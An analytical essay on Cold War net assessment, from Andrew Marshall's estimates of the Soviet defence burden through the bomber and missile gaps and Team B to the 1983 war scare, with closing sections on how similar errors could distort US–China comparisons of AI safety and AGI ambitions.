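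Marshall had rejected the low figures before the revision. He thought defence took 10% to 20% of Soviet output, not the 6% to 8% in past CIA studies. New intelligence suggested that Soviet arms production was less efficient than analysts had assumed, and he listed costs that the estimates missed or undercounted:

- Conscripts earned far less than they could have produced in civilian work. The CIA tried to correct for this, but Marshall thought similar distortions ran through the whole Soviet price system.
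- Military research got the best scientists, and their pay only partly reflected their quality.
- Other ministries and organisations paid for things the military used, including a programme of training before military service with 75,000 to 100,000 instructors.
- Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overheads by labour costs, which made weapons look cheap because weapons production used more machinery and fewer workers.

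The burden is defence spending divided by national output. Suppose an analyst puts spending at 24 and output at 400, a burden of 6%. If another 24 of military costs is hidden in civilian budgets, the burden is 48 out of 400, or 12%. If the weapons were underpriced by 24 instead, output rises too, because output includes weapons, and the burden is 48 out of 424, or 11.3%. If the analyst also overestimated the civilian economy, and total output was only 300, the burden is 48 out of 300, or 16%. Errors can also cancel out. If spending and output were both twice as high as the analyst thought, the burden would still be 6%.

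| Estimate | Period | Defence as a share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| Past CIA studies, as cited by Marshall in 1975 | Not given | 6–8% |
| Marshall, 1975 | Mid-1970s | 10–20% |
| CIA, after the revision | 1967–77 | 11–13%, depending on the definition |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Early 1970s | 12–14% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Early 1980s | 15–17% |

The 1986 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, which put the Pentagon's budget that year at 6.7% of American output.

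Marshall was right that the CIA's figures were too low, at least by the agency's own later reckoning, though the top of his own range was twice the bottom. Others also doubted the official figures. Schlesinger had accused the intelligence agencies of "drastically underestimating" the burden in 1960, and Marshall noted that the CIA itself had lost confidence in the low figure by 1975. Marshall was also criticising work he had helped to develop, since he had worked with the agency in the 1950s on costing the whole Soviet military effort.

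The size comparison had a different problem, which was that the result depended on whose prices were used. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* put the dollar cost of the Soviet effort in 1974 at about $93 billion, 20% above American spending. For 1976, the CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the gap at about a third. Marshall thought the method still underestimated the Soviet effort, but there is a standard economic reason to suspect the opposite. Countries tend to use more of whatever is cheap at home, so valuing their forces at a rival's prices tends to inflate the total. Suppose the Soviets have 40 soldiers and 10 machines, and the Americans have 20 of each. If a soldier costs 2 in America and a machine costs 1, the Soviet force is worth 90 and the American force 60. If those prices are reversed in the Soviet Union, both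 forces are worth 60. Both calculations are valid, but only the one in American prices shows a Soviet lead.

The size of the Soviet military burden remained uncertain after the Soviet Union fell. Soviet officials set prices, so even complete accounts would show what the military paid and not what the country gave up. Some later evidence suggests the burden was high. Balzer, citing histories written after the Cold War, reports that the Soviets spent 1% to 2% of output on underground command centres. If that is right, those centres alone took up the equivalent of a sixth to a third of the old CIA estimate of the total burden, which was 6% of output.

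A heavy burden also did not mean that Soviet leaders would give up. According to the CIA, the few Politburo members who had mentioned the burden said that the country would meet its defence needs for as long as necessary. Marshall wrote in his memo that analysts needed to know how Soviet decision-makers saw the cost, and that they could not learn this from economic figures.

### Could the United States make the Soviets overspend?

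In 1972 Marshall wrote *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a RAND report that set out the thinking behind much of his later work. He assumed that the rivalry would continue for a very long time and asked how well the United States was doing in it, while arms control experts were asking how to keep the arms race stable. Both sides had limited money, so the value of an American weapon depended partly on how the Soviets would respond to it. He recommended finding areas where the United States had an advantage and steering the competition towards them.

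Later admirers make the report sound more confident than it apparently was. Balzer writes that Marshall and Schlesinger expected the Soviets to struggle over the long run. Schutte, however, writes that Marshall worried that the Soviets were catching up by using their resources efficiently, while American inefficiency might price the United States out of the competition. Marshall relied partly on CIA figures that showed the Soviet defence budget growing without placing a heavier burden on the economy. Three years later he told Congress that such figures were suspect. He deserves credit for changing his mind, but the 1972 framework did not begin with a correct diagnosis of Soviet economic weakness.

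The best-known application of the idea involved bombers. The Soviet Union had a very long border and a deep fear of air attack. If the United States built bombers that could fly under Soviet radar, the Soviets might spend heavily on new radars, interceptors and missiles, leaving less for weapons that could hit America. Schlesinger used this argument for the B-1 bomber when he was defense secretary in the 1970s, and made a similar one for cruise missiles. Net assessment could help identify how the Soviets tended to react, but Marshall had limited the method to diagnosis, and deciding to exploit that tendency was a matter of strategy.

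In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made "competitive strategies" official policy. According to Andre (1990), *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a review written for the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, planners were supposed to match a lasting American strength against a lasting Soviet weakness, then think through at least the American move, the Soviet response and the American counter-response. They were also supposed to look 15 to 20 years beyond the current budget plan. Not everyone saw the need for the policy. When Weinberger's staff asked for examples of programmes that supported it, one of the armed services replied that its entire current budget plan was a competitive strategy. By January 1989 the initiative had practically stopped.

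Weinberger presented American bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace as a past success. Marshall was more careful about such cases. In a passage quoted by Andre, he recalled that people had deliberately tried to influence Soviet spending, but that "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". The benefits had seemed almost self-evident to them.

A policy of building bombers to make the Soviets spend more on air defence deserves credit only for spending that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the United States spends 10 on bombers and the Soviets spend 30 on air defence, but would have spent 25 anyway. The bombers caused only 5 of the Soviet spending, so the United States spent twice as much as it made the Soviets spend, not a third as much. The bombers might still be worth buying for other reasons.

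Loftus and Marshall's own work makes the problem worse, because they had explained Soviet air defence largely by history and bureaucratic habit. A service that spends out of habit would do so even without American bombers. Schlesinger answered that organisations respond selectively, to the threats they have learned to fear. That is plausible, and it might explain why the Soviets would react to bombers more than to other threats, but it doesn't show how much they reacted.

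Balzer offers some evidence that American weapons led the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence. After the United States deployed the B-1 and new missiles in the mid-1980s, Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8%. A Soviet general later said that his country's air defences had not been designed to detect such missiles. But if air defence still took 15% of military spending, as it had in the 1960s, the increase would have added only 1.2% to the military budget. The military took about 16% of output, so that comes to roughly 0.2% of output. The effect would be larger if spending rose that much every year, but Balzer does not say that it did. The American weapons may well have made Soviet defences less useful, but this figure does not show that they did much to exhaust the Soviet economy.

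### Checking the record

Marshall's admirers also credit him with foresight about precision warfare and China. In the 1990s he became known for the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that precise weapons, sensors and computers would transform war. He had earlier chaired a working group for the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), which predicted that military technology would change substantially within 20 years. The prediction was correct, but so general that it was unlikely to be wrong. CNAS credits the office with a bolder judgment in the 1990s, that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner. China's military growth since then fits that judgment, though it does not prove what Chinese leaders intended 30 years ago. CNAS made this claim while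 arguing for the office's survival, three weeks after Hegseth had ordered its closure.

Marshall's influence doesn't show that he predicted Soviet forces correctly. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main writer of several Chinese defence white papers, calling Marshall "our great hero" and saying that the Chinese had translated every word he wrote. This is strong evidence that people in Beijing read him, but if they also acted on what they read, Marshall may have helped to bring about some of the changes he predicted. He influenced scholars too. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, treated a government as a group of large organisations and political players. The theory became famous, and Allison later named Marshall as the main intellectual force behind the organisational part of it.

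Much of the evidence is still unavailable. Project Sovoy's reports remained secret when Schutte was writing, and even RAND's 1972 report, known in German translation as *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*, did not become public until March 2010. The people who have told the story often knew Marshall well. Schutte interviewed him twice and drew on a much longer set of interviews for an autobiography that Marshall never finished. Two of Marshall's longtime associates did much of the work to get the documents released. Even Balzer's comparison of Soviet spending on air defence and offensive forces comes from an article about Marshall's legacy. In *Casting Net Assessment* (2012), the thesis version of the biography, Schutte acknowledges that oral history is "subjective testimony, not objective evidence", and he preferred documents where he could find them.

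The 1975 letter to Congress is the best evidence because it avoids most of these problems. It is dated and gives Marshall's range, which can be compared with a rival estimate, and the CIA later revised its own figure most of the way towards his for its own reasons. The 1963 report on Soviet organisations is also dated and can be compared with a rival theory, but outsiders know it mainly through summaries and quotations. In the case of the bombers, nobody seems to have written down beforehand how much extra the Soviets would spend, so there is no prediction to check.

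No one outside the Pentagon knows how many of the office's assessments were wrong, and its supporters had little reason to publicise the failures. Five famous successes would be an excellent record out of six attempts but a poor one out of 100.

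## How did Cold War assessments go wrong?

American officials overestimated the number of Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s and of Soviet missiles a few years later, then underestimated the number of missiles in the 1960s. In the 1980s they prepared for a long rivalry with the Soviet Union, which collapsed within a decade. Net assessment contributed only to the last of these mistakes. The others began in intelligence estimates and official forecasts, which covered only the Soviet side. Politicians made the missile overestimate worse when they compared the estimates with American plans.

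### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, the Soviets flew what were probably the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of early estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since an air force can never get all its aircraft into the air at once, they assumed the Soviets had up to 40.

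In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (turboprop bombers), and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service. The agencies cut the forecast as evidence came in. According to a White House *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, they lowered their figure for 1959 to 250–450 heavy bombers and tankers in the 1957 estimate, and to 100–150 a year later.

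The air show explains the 40, but the analysts got from there to the 400 by reasoning about what Soviet leaders would want. They thought those leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. The analysts also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what happened, but they put this warning in the foreword rather than in the conclusions with the number.

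The agencies called these figures "gross". They estimated that up to 640 Soviet bombers could reach their target areas in 1959, before subtracting any that American defences would shoot down. They wrote the estimate as an input to a separate study of Soviet "net" capabilities. Anyone who compared it only with the number of American bombers was leaving out the air defences.

### The missile gap

The next error was much larger. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 paper by an agency official, Howard Stoertz, records that in February 1960 the agencies projected 140–200 launchers for mid-1961, and that in September 1961 they put the current number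 at 10–25. The true number was four, according to Day in *Of myths and missiles*.

Analysts knew a good deal about the missile but very little about how many the Soviets had. They could monitor test flights but could not see into the factories or watch most of the possible launch sites. They reasonably decided that a lack of evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of missiles, but this left them with hardly anything that could lower their estimate. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, drafted a note saying of this evidence that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". The agencies gave numbers anyway, because the threat was important and defence planners needed figures.

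There was already some evidence against the estimate. According to a Department of Defense history, a working group reported in April 1960 that the Soviets had only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate at the time was that the Soviets would have 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. The CIA's director heard the finding, and officials set up a permanent working group in response, but the estimate was still much the same at the presidential election in November.

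The "missile gap" came from a bad comparison. Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that people compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. Suppose two countries could each build 500 missiles, but each plans to build only 50. By this method, each would find a gap of 450 in the other's favour. The United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles in place than the Soviet Union during the period of the supposed gap.

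Several parties had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet strength. The Air Force stood to gain from a larger Soviet threat and often argued that the joint estimates were too low, while the Army often argued that they were too high. John F. Kennedy, running for president against the party in power, relied on the Air Force's figures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed it. This doesn't prove that American officials were dishonest, but according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), air-power advocates had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, six years before anyone in the West saw the Soviet Bison bomber.

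Stoertz argued that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it, because the agencies did not publish them or compare them with American forces. He wrote the paper for the CIA director's possible use with a new administration, so it is partly a defence of the agency. Still, the agencies misjudged Soviet missile numbers, while other people made the public comparison with American forces.

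### Too few missiles in the 1960s

After 1961 American analysts could count existing Soviet missiles accurately, largely because of satellite photographs. They still had to guess how many more the Soviets would build, and now they usually guessed too low. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, showed this in 1974 by comparing the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. In 1965, for example, McNamara said the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers, but by 1975 they had overtaken the United States.

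A forecast of a small Soviet missile force may have described Soviet plans correctly at the time. The Strategy Bridge reports that in the early 1960s the Kremlin considered about 200 intercontinental missiles a viable deterrent, and Balzer thinks Soviet leaders changed their plans after the Cuban missile crisis. Poor counting was probably not the cause of the error, since photographs could not have revealed a decision that Soviet leaders had not yet made.

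Wohlstetter used his findings to dispute the common belief that the government always exaggerates threats. A reply in The New York Review of Books objected that Soviet forces had rarely turned out larger than the agencies' "worst case", and that pessimistic officials treated the worst case as the probable one. Both could be right. Suppose analysts give 200 missiles as the likely figure and 400 as the worst case, and the Soviets build 300. The likely figure is 100 too low, but an official who plans for the worst case expects 100 too many.

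### A rival that might collapse

In November 1983 the Defense Department and the CIA produced a secret Joint Net Assessment. *WarGames for real* (2021), an online article, quotes the assessment's judgment that the Soviets had "some clear advantages", which would continue but might narrow somewhat over the next ten years. The Soviet Union broke up eight years later. The military comparison may have been right for 1983, but the quoted passage projects the balance ten years ahead without allowing for the chance that the Soviet Union would collapse. This was an error in net assessment itself, though it is unclear how much of the document came from Marshall's office.

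Marshall had a reason to ask whether the Soviet Union might collapse, since he thought its defence burden was much heavier than the CIA estimated. But one can know that a state is under strain without knowing whether or when it will collapse. His 1972 framework also assumed the rivalry would continue for a very long time.

Intelligence analysts had a similar habit. In December 1983 a review panel working for the CIA's director blamed past failures on an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting" and a bias towards expecting existing trends to continue. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, repeated the criticism and added that analysts tend to underestimate the possibility of change because the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will be like today.

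From 1981 the Pentagon published an illustrated series, *Soviet Military Power*. According to Carafano's *Measuring Military Power* (2014), the series was meant to let the public compare the Soviet threat with American defences, and critics said it overstated Soviet forces. The government had a motive to exaggerate, because it was justifying a large military build-up. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces that build-up to alarm about the growing number of warheads on Soviet missiles.

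The Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power* (1990) in September of that year. According to *Thirty Minutes Away*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon still saw the Soviets building a force that could strike first against American missile silos. That may have described the weapons accurately, but the Soviet Union dissolved 15 months after the report came out.

| Subject | American estimate | What happened | Where the error arose |
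|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in mid-1959 | 700 (made in 1956) | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears kept in service | Intelligence estimate |
| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 | 500 (1957), then 140–200 launchers (1960) | Four | Intelligence estimate, made worse by public comparisons |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles in 1975 | No attempt to match America's 1,054 (1965) | 1,572 | Pentagon forecast |
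| The Soviet position over the next ten years | Advantages continue, perhaps narrowing (1983) | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | Net assessment |

### Moscow's own score

The 1983 assessment was right about one thing, that the Soviets probably did not think their advantage was so great. The KGB had a computer model that showed the Soviet Union falling behind.

Soviet officials spoke of the "correlation of forces", the overall balance between the two sides, which in principle included political and economic strength as well as weapons. In the mid-1970s the KGB developed a model, known as VRYAN from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", to measure this balance. The model became linked to Operation RYaN, a wider effort to spot Western preparations for such an attack.

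The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives the fullest description of the model. The KGB began using it in 1979 with 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the factors the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model expressed Soviet power as a single number, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though it preferred 70 to allow a margin, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

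The United States always scored 100, so the Soviet score could fall even as the Soviet Union grew stronger. Suppose the Soviet Union starts with 60 units of power and the United States with 100. If Soviet power grows by 5% to 63 and American power grows by 40% to 140, the Soviet score falls from 60 to 45. The computer now shows the Soviet Union close to disaster, even though it has more power than when it was "safe".

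The score also did not measure whether the United States wanted to attack. KGB analysts assumed that decisive superiority might tempt it to do so. Even with a low score, the Soviets might still have been able to deter an attack. The Board estimated that after a surprise American strike, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads could still have destroyed every large American city.

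Soviet military doctrine made a falling score more dangerous. It held that launching nuclear weapons first would give a side an overwhelming advantage, so a government that expected to keep falling behind might be tempted to strike early. The model may have appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and it gave a scientific-looking answer to a confusing problem.

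It is uncertain how much this mattered in practice. One passage in the Board's review mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would show where the claim came from. The Politburo reportedly received results every month, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on them, and called the model's influence on Politburo thinking "not clear".

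### How serious was the 1983 war scare?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on an unusually high alert. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe there was a real danger of war, and dismissed their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board rejected this conclusion in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets.

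The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns to open government records, takes a similar view. It published a memo in which Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe at the time, wrote that the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. It also cites a complaint, in a Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack.

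In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) disputes the story of a near-war, which he argues rests mostly on the recollections of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Using archives from across the former Soviet bloc, he found that officials watched the exercise without considering that it might hide a surprise attack. He describes RYaN as a research project that was years from being ready. Its 292 warning signs, which ranged from unusually full car parks to the mass slaughter of livestock, were not final until 1986. The head of East Germany's foreign intelligence thought RYaN was a "burdensome waste of time".

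This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account that a model was running in 1979. Perhaps the KGB was already calculating relative power while it argued about the warning signs, though neither Miles nor the Board says so. The National Security Archive (2018) acknowledges that Soviet documents on the scare are scarce. The evidence shows that Soviet leaders feared American superiority, which Miles accepts, and that some air units went on alert, but there is much weaker evidence that Moscow nearly attacked.

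The Board's advice to American analysts is useful whichever side is right. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour and estimate both its probability and the harm if the United States wrongly rejected it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Soviet fear is real. An analyst who has to choose one answer will call it propaganda. But if a provocative exercise would do 100 units of harm when the fear is real, the expected harm is 10. If toning the exercise down would do only 2 units of harm, it is worth doing.

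Many officials also told the Board that they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. Net assessment was supposed to compare the two sides' actions in this way, but apparently nobody had done so. The Board did not do it either, though it recommended a review.

### Criticisms of Marshall's office

Critics could accuse the Office of Net Assessment of inflating threats. An office that studies rivals decades ahead has a reason to find dangerous ones, and its support for Air-Sea Battle encouraged the Pentagon to prepare for war with China. Marshall also believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet military effort. His defenders can answer that his best-documented judgment, on the defence burden, pointed to a Soviet weakness. Carafano credits the office with helping to show that a strict count of forces did not reflect the true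 military balance. These are good but partial answers, because an alarmed reader could read a heavy burden as determination instead of strain.

The argument over secrecy is harder to settle. Secrecy let the office use intelligence and write frankly about American weaknesses. The missile gap offers some support for secrecy, since politicians misused estimates that the agencies had not published. But the 1960 finding that the Soviets had one missile site also stayed inside the government while the public worried about hundreds of missiles. Letting in a few outsiders was not enough to prevent the error, as the estimates were still far too high after the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959.

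The most serious criticism is that nobody can test many of the office's claims. Watts's argument that no formula can choose the right measures also applies to the office's critics. He concedes that he did not pick his historical examples at random, but argues that he needs only some cases in which the right measures differ. That is a fair answer to people who want a formula, but it does not show how often the office was right.

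Carafano's preferred remedy is a public measure of American military power that officials would repeat in the same form every year. This would make changes easy to see but bring back some of the problems of an index. In 1983, the CIA's review panel suggested a less rigid approach in which every estimate would list future events that would change its conclusions. Assessors could do this without making a point forecast, and outsiders could check the list years later if someone eventually published it.

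### Errors that an AI comparison could inherit

A comparison of countries' AI safety could easily go wrong by counting only what is visible. Published papers, official institutes and announced policies are easy to count, like bombers at an air show, but a company's internal tests and a ministry's real ability to halt a system are much harder to see. An analyst who finds no published safety work in a rival country should not conclude that none exists, but assuming that there must be plenty would repeat the reasoning behind the missile gap. It would be better to record the amount as unknown and say what evidence would settle the question.

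Worst-case reasoning could also produce a false gap in safety. An American official might compare the worst that Chinese companies could do, which is release models without testing them, with the testing that American companies plan to do. A Chinese official could make the reverse comparison, and each would conclude that the other country was reckless. A fair assessment would compare the two countries' plans, and separately compare what their companies actually do.

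Many people would also have an incentive to find a gap. An AI company might argue that rules at home should be looser so that a careless rival doesn't get ahead, while a regulator might argue that it needs a bigger budget because a careful rival is already ahead. The countries being assessed would have reasons to mislead, too. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength to frighten Americans, and a government today might exaggerate its safeguards to reassure them. Assessors cannot remove these incentives, but they can ask who supplied each figure and what that person would gain if others believed it.

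## What is mirror-imaging, and how could it distort a comparison of the United States and China?

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks the way you do. Analysts are most tempted to make it when they can see what a rival has built but not why, because they need a motive to explain the facts and they know their own motives best. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B accused American intelligence of having made this error about the Soviet Union for more than a decade. The accusation was largely correct, although Team B's own conclusions about the Soviet Union were mostly wrong.

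### The Team B exercise

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed the exercise because its members thought the official estimates understated the Soviet nuclear threat. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the CIA's director, William Colby, held off a first proposal in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, accepted a second in 1976. Three teams of outsiders saw the same secret data as the government's analysts and wrote their own reports. Two teams dealt with technical questions, and the third, which is usually the one meant by "Team B", dealt with what the Soviets wanted.

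The historian Richard Pipes led the team. In its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that the organisers had picked its members for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated. They had at most twelve weeks, and Andrew Marshall was one of the experts who briefed them. They did not attempt a net assessment and hardly discussed American forces.

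They complained mainly that the agencies relied on photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what weapons the Soviets had but not what they were for. Analysts filled the gap with American ideas, often without noticing. Americans mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Americans saw military spending as a regrettable cost, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders were eager to move money to civilian uses. Analysts even described Soviet officials as doubtful about civil defence, a doubt many American officials had about their own shelters and evacuation plans.

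Staff at the intelligence agencies accepted much of this. In a draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they checked estimates going back to 1960 and found the charge of mirror-imaging "sustained". The estimates of the 1960s, for instance, held that the Soviets would be satisfied with rough equality in missiles. The reviewers thought that if analysts had noticed from Soviet military writings that the rocket forces had developed as an extension of the artillery, they would have expected the Soviets to want more. But the reviewers rejected some of Team B's other examples, such as submarine detection, where the agencies had discussed the differences between the two countries and reached another conclusion.

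Even the missile example is a complicated case of mirror-imaging, because analysts would have come closer if they had expected the Soviets to do what the Americans had done. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. Raymond Garthoff points out in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of these estimates, that the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000. The analysts had assumed that Moscow held a theory of deterrence that Washington itself did not follow.

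### What Team B got wrong

Team B's own predictions did badly.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly convert SS-20s to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| Submarine detection | The Soviets might already have new systems in use | No such threat appeared |
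| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy did not hold it back | Soviet leaders had just cut back its rate and did not raise it for nine years |
| The next ten years | The Soviets might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. His judgment is harsher than the staff review's, partly because the reviewers were judging the agencies' methods in early 1977, while Garthoff could also check the predictions.

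Team B's argument about Soviet submarine detection repeated the reasoning behind the missile gap. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways of finding submarines without listening for them, and American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found the absence of one "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have already deployed one. A simpler explanation was that the research had not worked.

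The discovery that the Soviet military cost far more than the CIA had thought supported Marshall, and Team B started from it too. Marshall had asked how much of a burden this spending was, while Team B took it mainly as proof that Soviet leaders put the military first and would continue to do so. The new figures could support either reading, because a budget doesn't show how long a government can keep spending at that level.

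One of the technical teams examined missile accuracy. The Senate committee thought the technical teams were the most useful because the outsiders and the government's analysts had listened to each other, but this did not guarantee a correct answer. After 1976 the agencies generally estimated that half the warheads from the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads would land within about 400 metres of the target, down from 470. According to Soviet archives described in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, the true figure was 650 to 700 metres. The agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres for the next version, which achieved about 400 in tests.

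These distances matter a great deal when the target is a missile in a concrete silo. Suppose a warhead has to land within 250 metres to destroy the silo. If half of warheads land that close, two warheads have a 75% chance of destroying it. If half land only within 400 metres, the usual formula for scatter gives each warhead a chance of 1 − 0.5^((250/400)²), or about 24%, and two warheads have a 42% chance. In 1981 the agencies estimated that two actual Soviet warheads had a 75% to 80% chance. By 1991 the Soviets had barely reached the capability described in such estimates.

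### The opposite error

Team B tried to escape mirror-imaging by treating the Soviets as different from Americans in almost every way that mattered, and treating each difference as dangerous. On this theory, Soviet leaders who backed down in a crisis were waiting until they were stronger. If they told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, they were trying to influence foreign opinion, but if they told their own officials that socialism would triumph, they meant it. Each of these readings is possible, but together they made the theory very hard to disprove, because almost nothing a Soviet leader did could count as evidence of limited aims.

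The team also missed real similarities. It held that the Soviet build-up exceeded what mutual deterrence required. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but as Garthoff notes, the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. An analyst who thinks such a build-up proves aggressive intent should explain why the American build-up did not.

The choice of members made this error likely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the team's make-up had "predetermined" the outcome, but did not judge which side was right about the Soviets. The staff reviewers had hoped for a well-supported case from the same data, but complained that the team's alternative view was "asserted, not documented".

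Some of the evidence still favours Team B. The Strategy Bridge quotes a Soviet nuclear war planner who recalled after the Cold War that Moscow "strove to achieve superiority", and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American assessments of rivals still suffer from the faults Team B identified. But other senior Soviet officers testified that they had not sought the ability to strike first or to fight a nuclear war. The archives support them on at least one major decision. Around 1970, after a fierce internal argument, Soviet leaders chose to put their new missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. Soviet leaders may have wanted superiority without planning to use it in a war.

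### Ways of guarding against both errors

One remedy is to study the rival's organisations and circumstances, as Marshall and Loftus did at RAND. American analysts had mostly been measuring Soviet air defences against their own bombers, and were puzzled that the Soviets spent so much on defences those bombers could get through. Some guessed, wrongly, that one of the anti-aircraft missiles must secretly be able to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Soviets also had to defend against other air forces in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

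Analysts can also read what the rival writes for its own people. In the early 1960s Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA, supplied secret editions of *Military Thought*, the journal of the Soviet General Staff. Analysts learned from them that Soviet officers disagreed about whether a world war would be a long ground war or a short nuclear one. A 1961 estimate that drew on these editions concluded that Soviet leaders did not want a war and suggested that several hundred intercontinental missiles would meet Soviet needs. By mid-1967 the Soviets had nearly 700, with more on the way, so even secret documents had not shown analysts how much the Soviets would build. Team B also put great weight on internal doctrine and reached a much more alarming conclusion. Generals write about winning wars because that is their job, so it is risky to treat their journal as the policy of the whole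 government.

Rival teams of analysts are a third remedy, and they are still worth using despite Team B's failure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought outside criticism was legitimate but wanted the critics to represent a broad range of views. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous experts. In *Recommendations of Team "B"*, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues proposed assembling a new outside team about every two years, with different members each time. They also wanted each major estimate to include a review of the past two to ten years of estimates, written by people who had not worked on them. The second idea is probably better, since it would have exposed Team B's mistakes as readily as the CIA's. The board had not set up a team to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked, and by 1986 such a team's report would have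 been the most useful.

### Does China want artificial general intelligence?

Several leading American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that the Chinese government is not trying to do the same. He thinks Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He cites the national "AI Plus" programme, which aims to spread AI across industries, and the priority that the latest five-year plan gives to robots and other physical uses of AI. An American analyst could easily assume instead that the Chinese government shares the American laboratories' goal.

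By contrast, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. It also describes Chinese laboratories as trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and was arguing for tighter limits on their supply of chips, so it had an interest in describing a close race. Its claim is also compatible with Chan's, because a government can want to lead in AI without wanting AGI, and Anthropic notes that Beijing gives adoption high priority.

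It is hard to settle the question by watching what China does, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A country that wanted AGI but lacked the computing power would work on efficient models and practical uses, and so would a country that had never wanted AGI. Chan attributes China's approach to both shortages and policy. A better test would be how China uses the extra chips if the shortage eases. Chan's account will look weaker if officials steer them towards training much larger models, and stronger if they go mostly to factories and hospitals.

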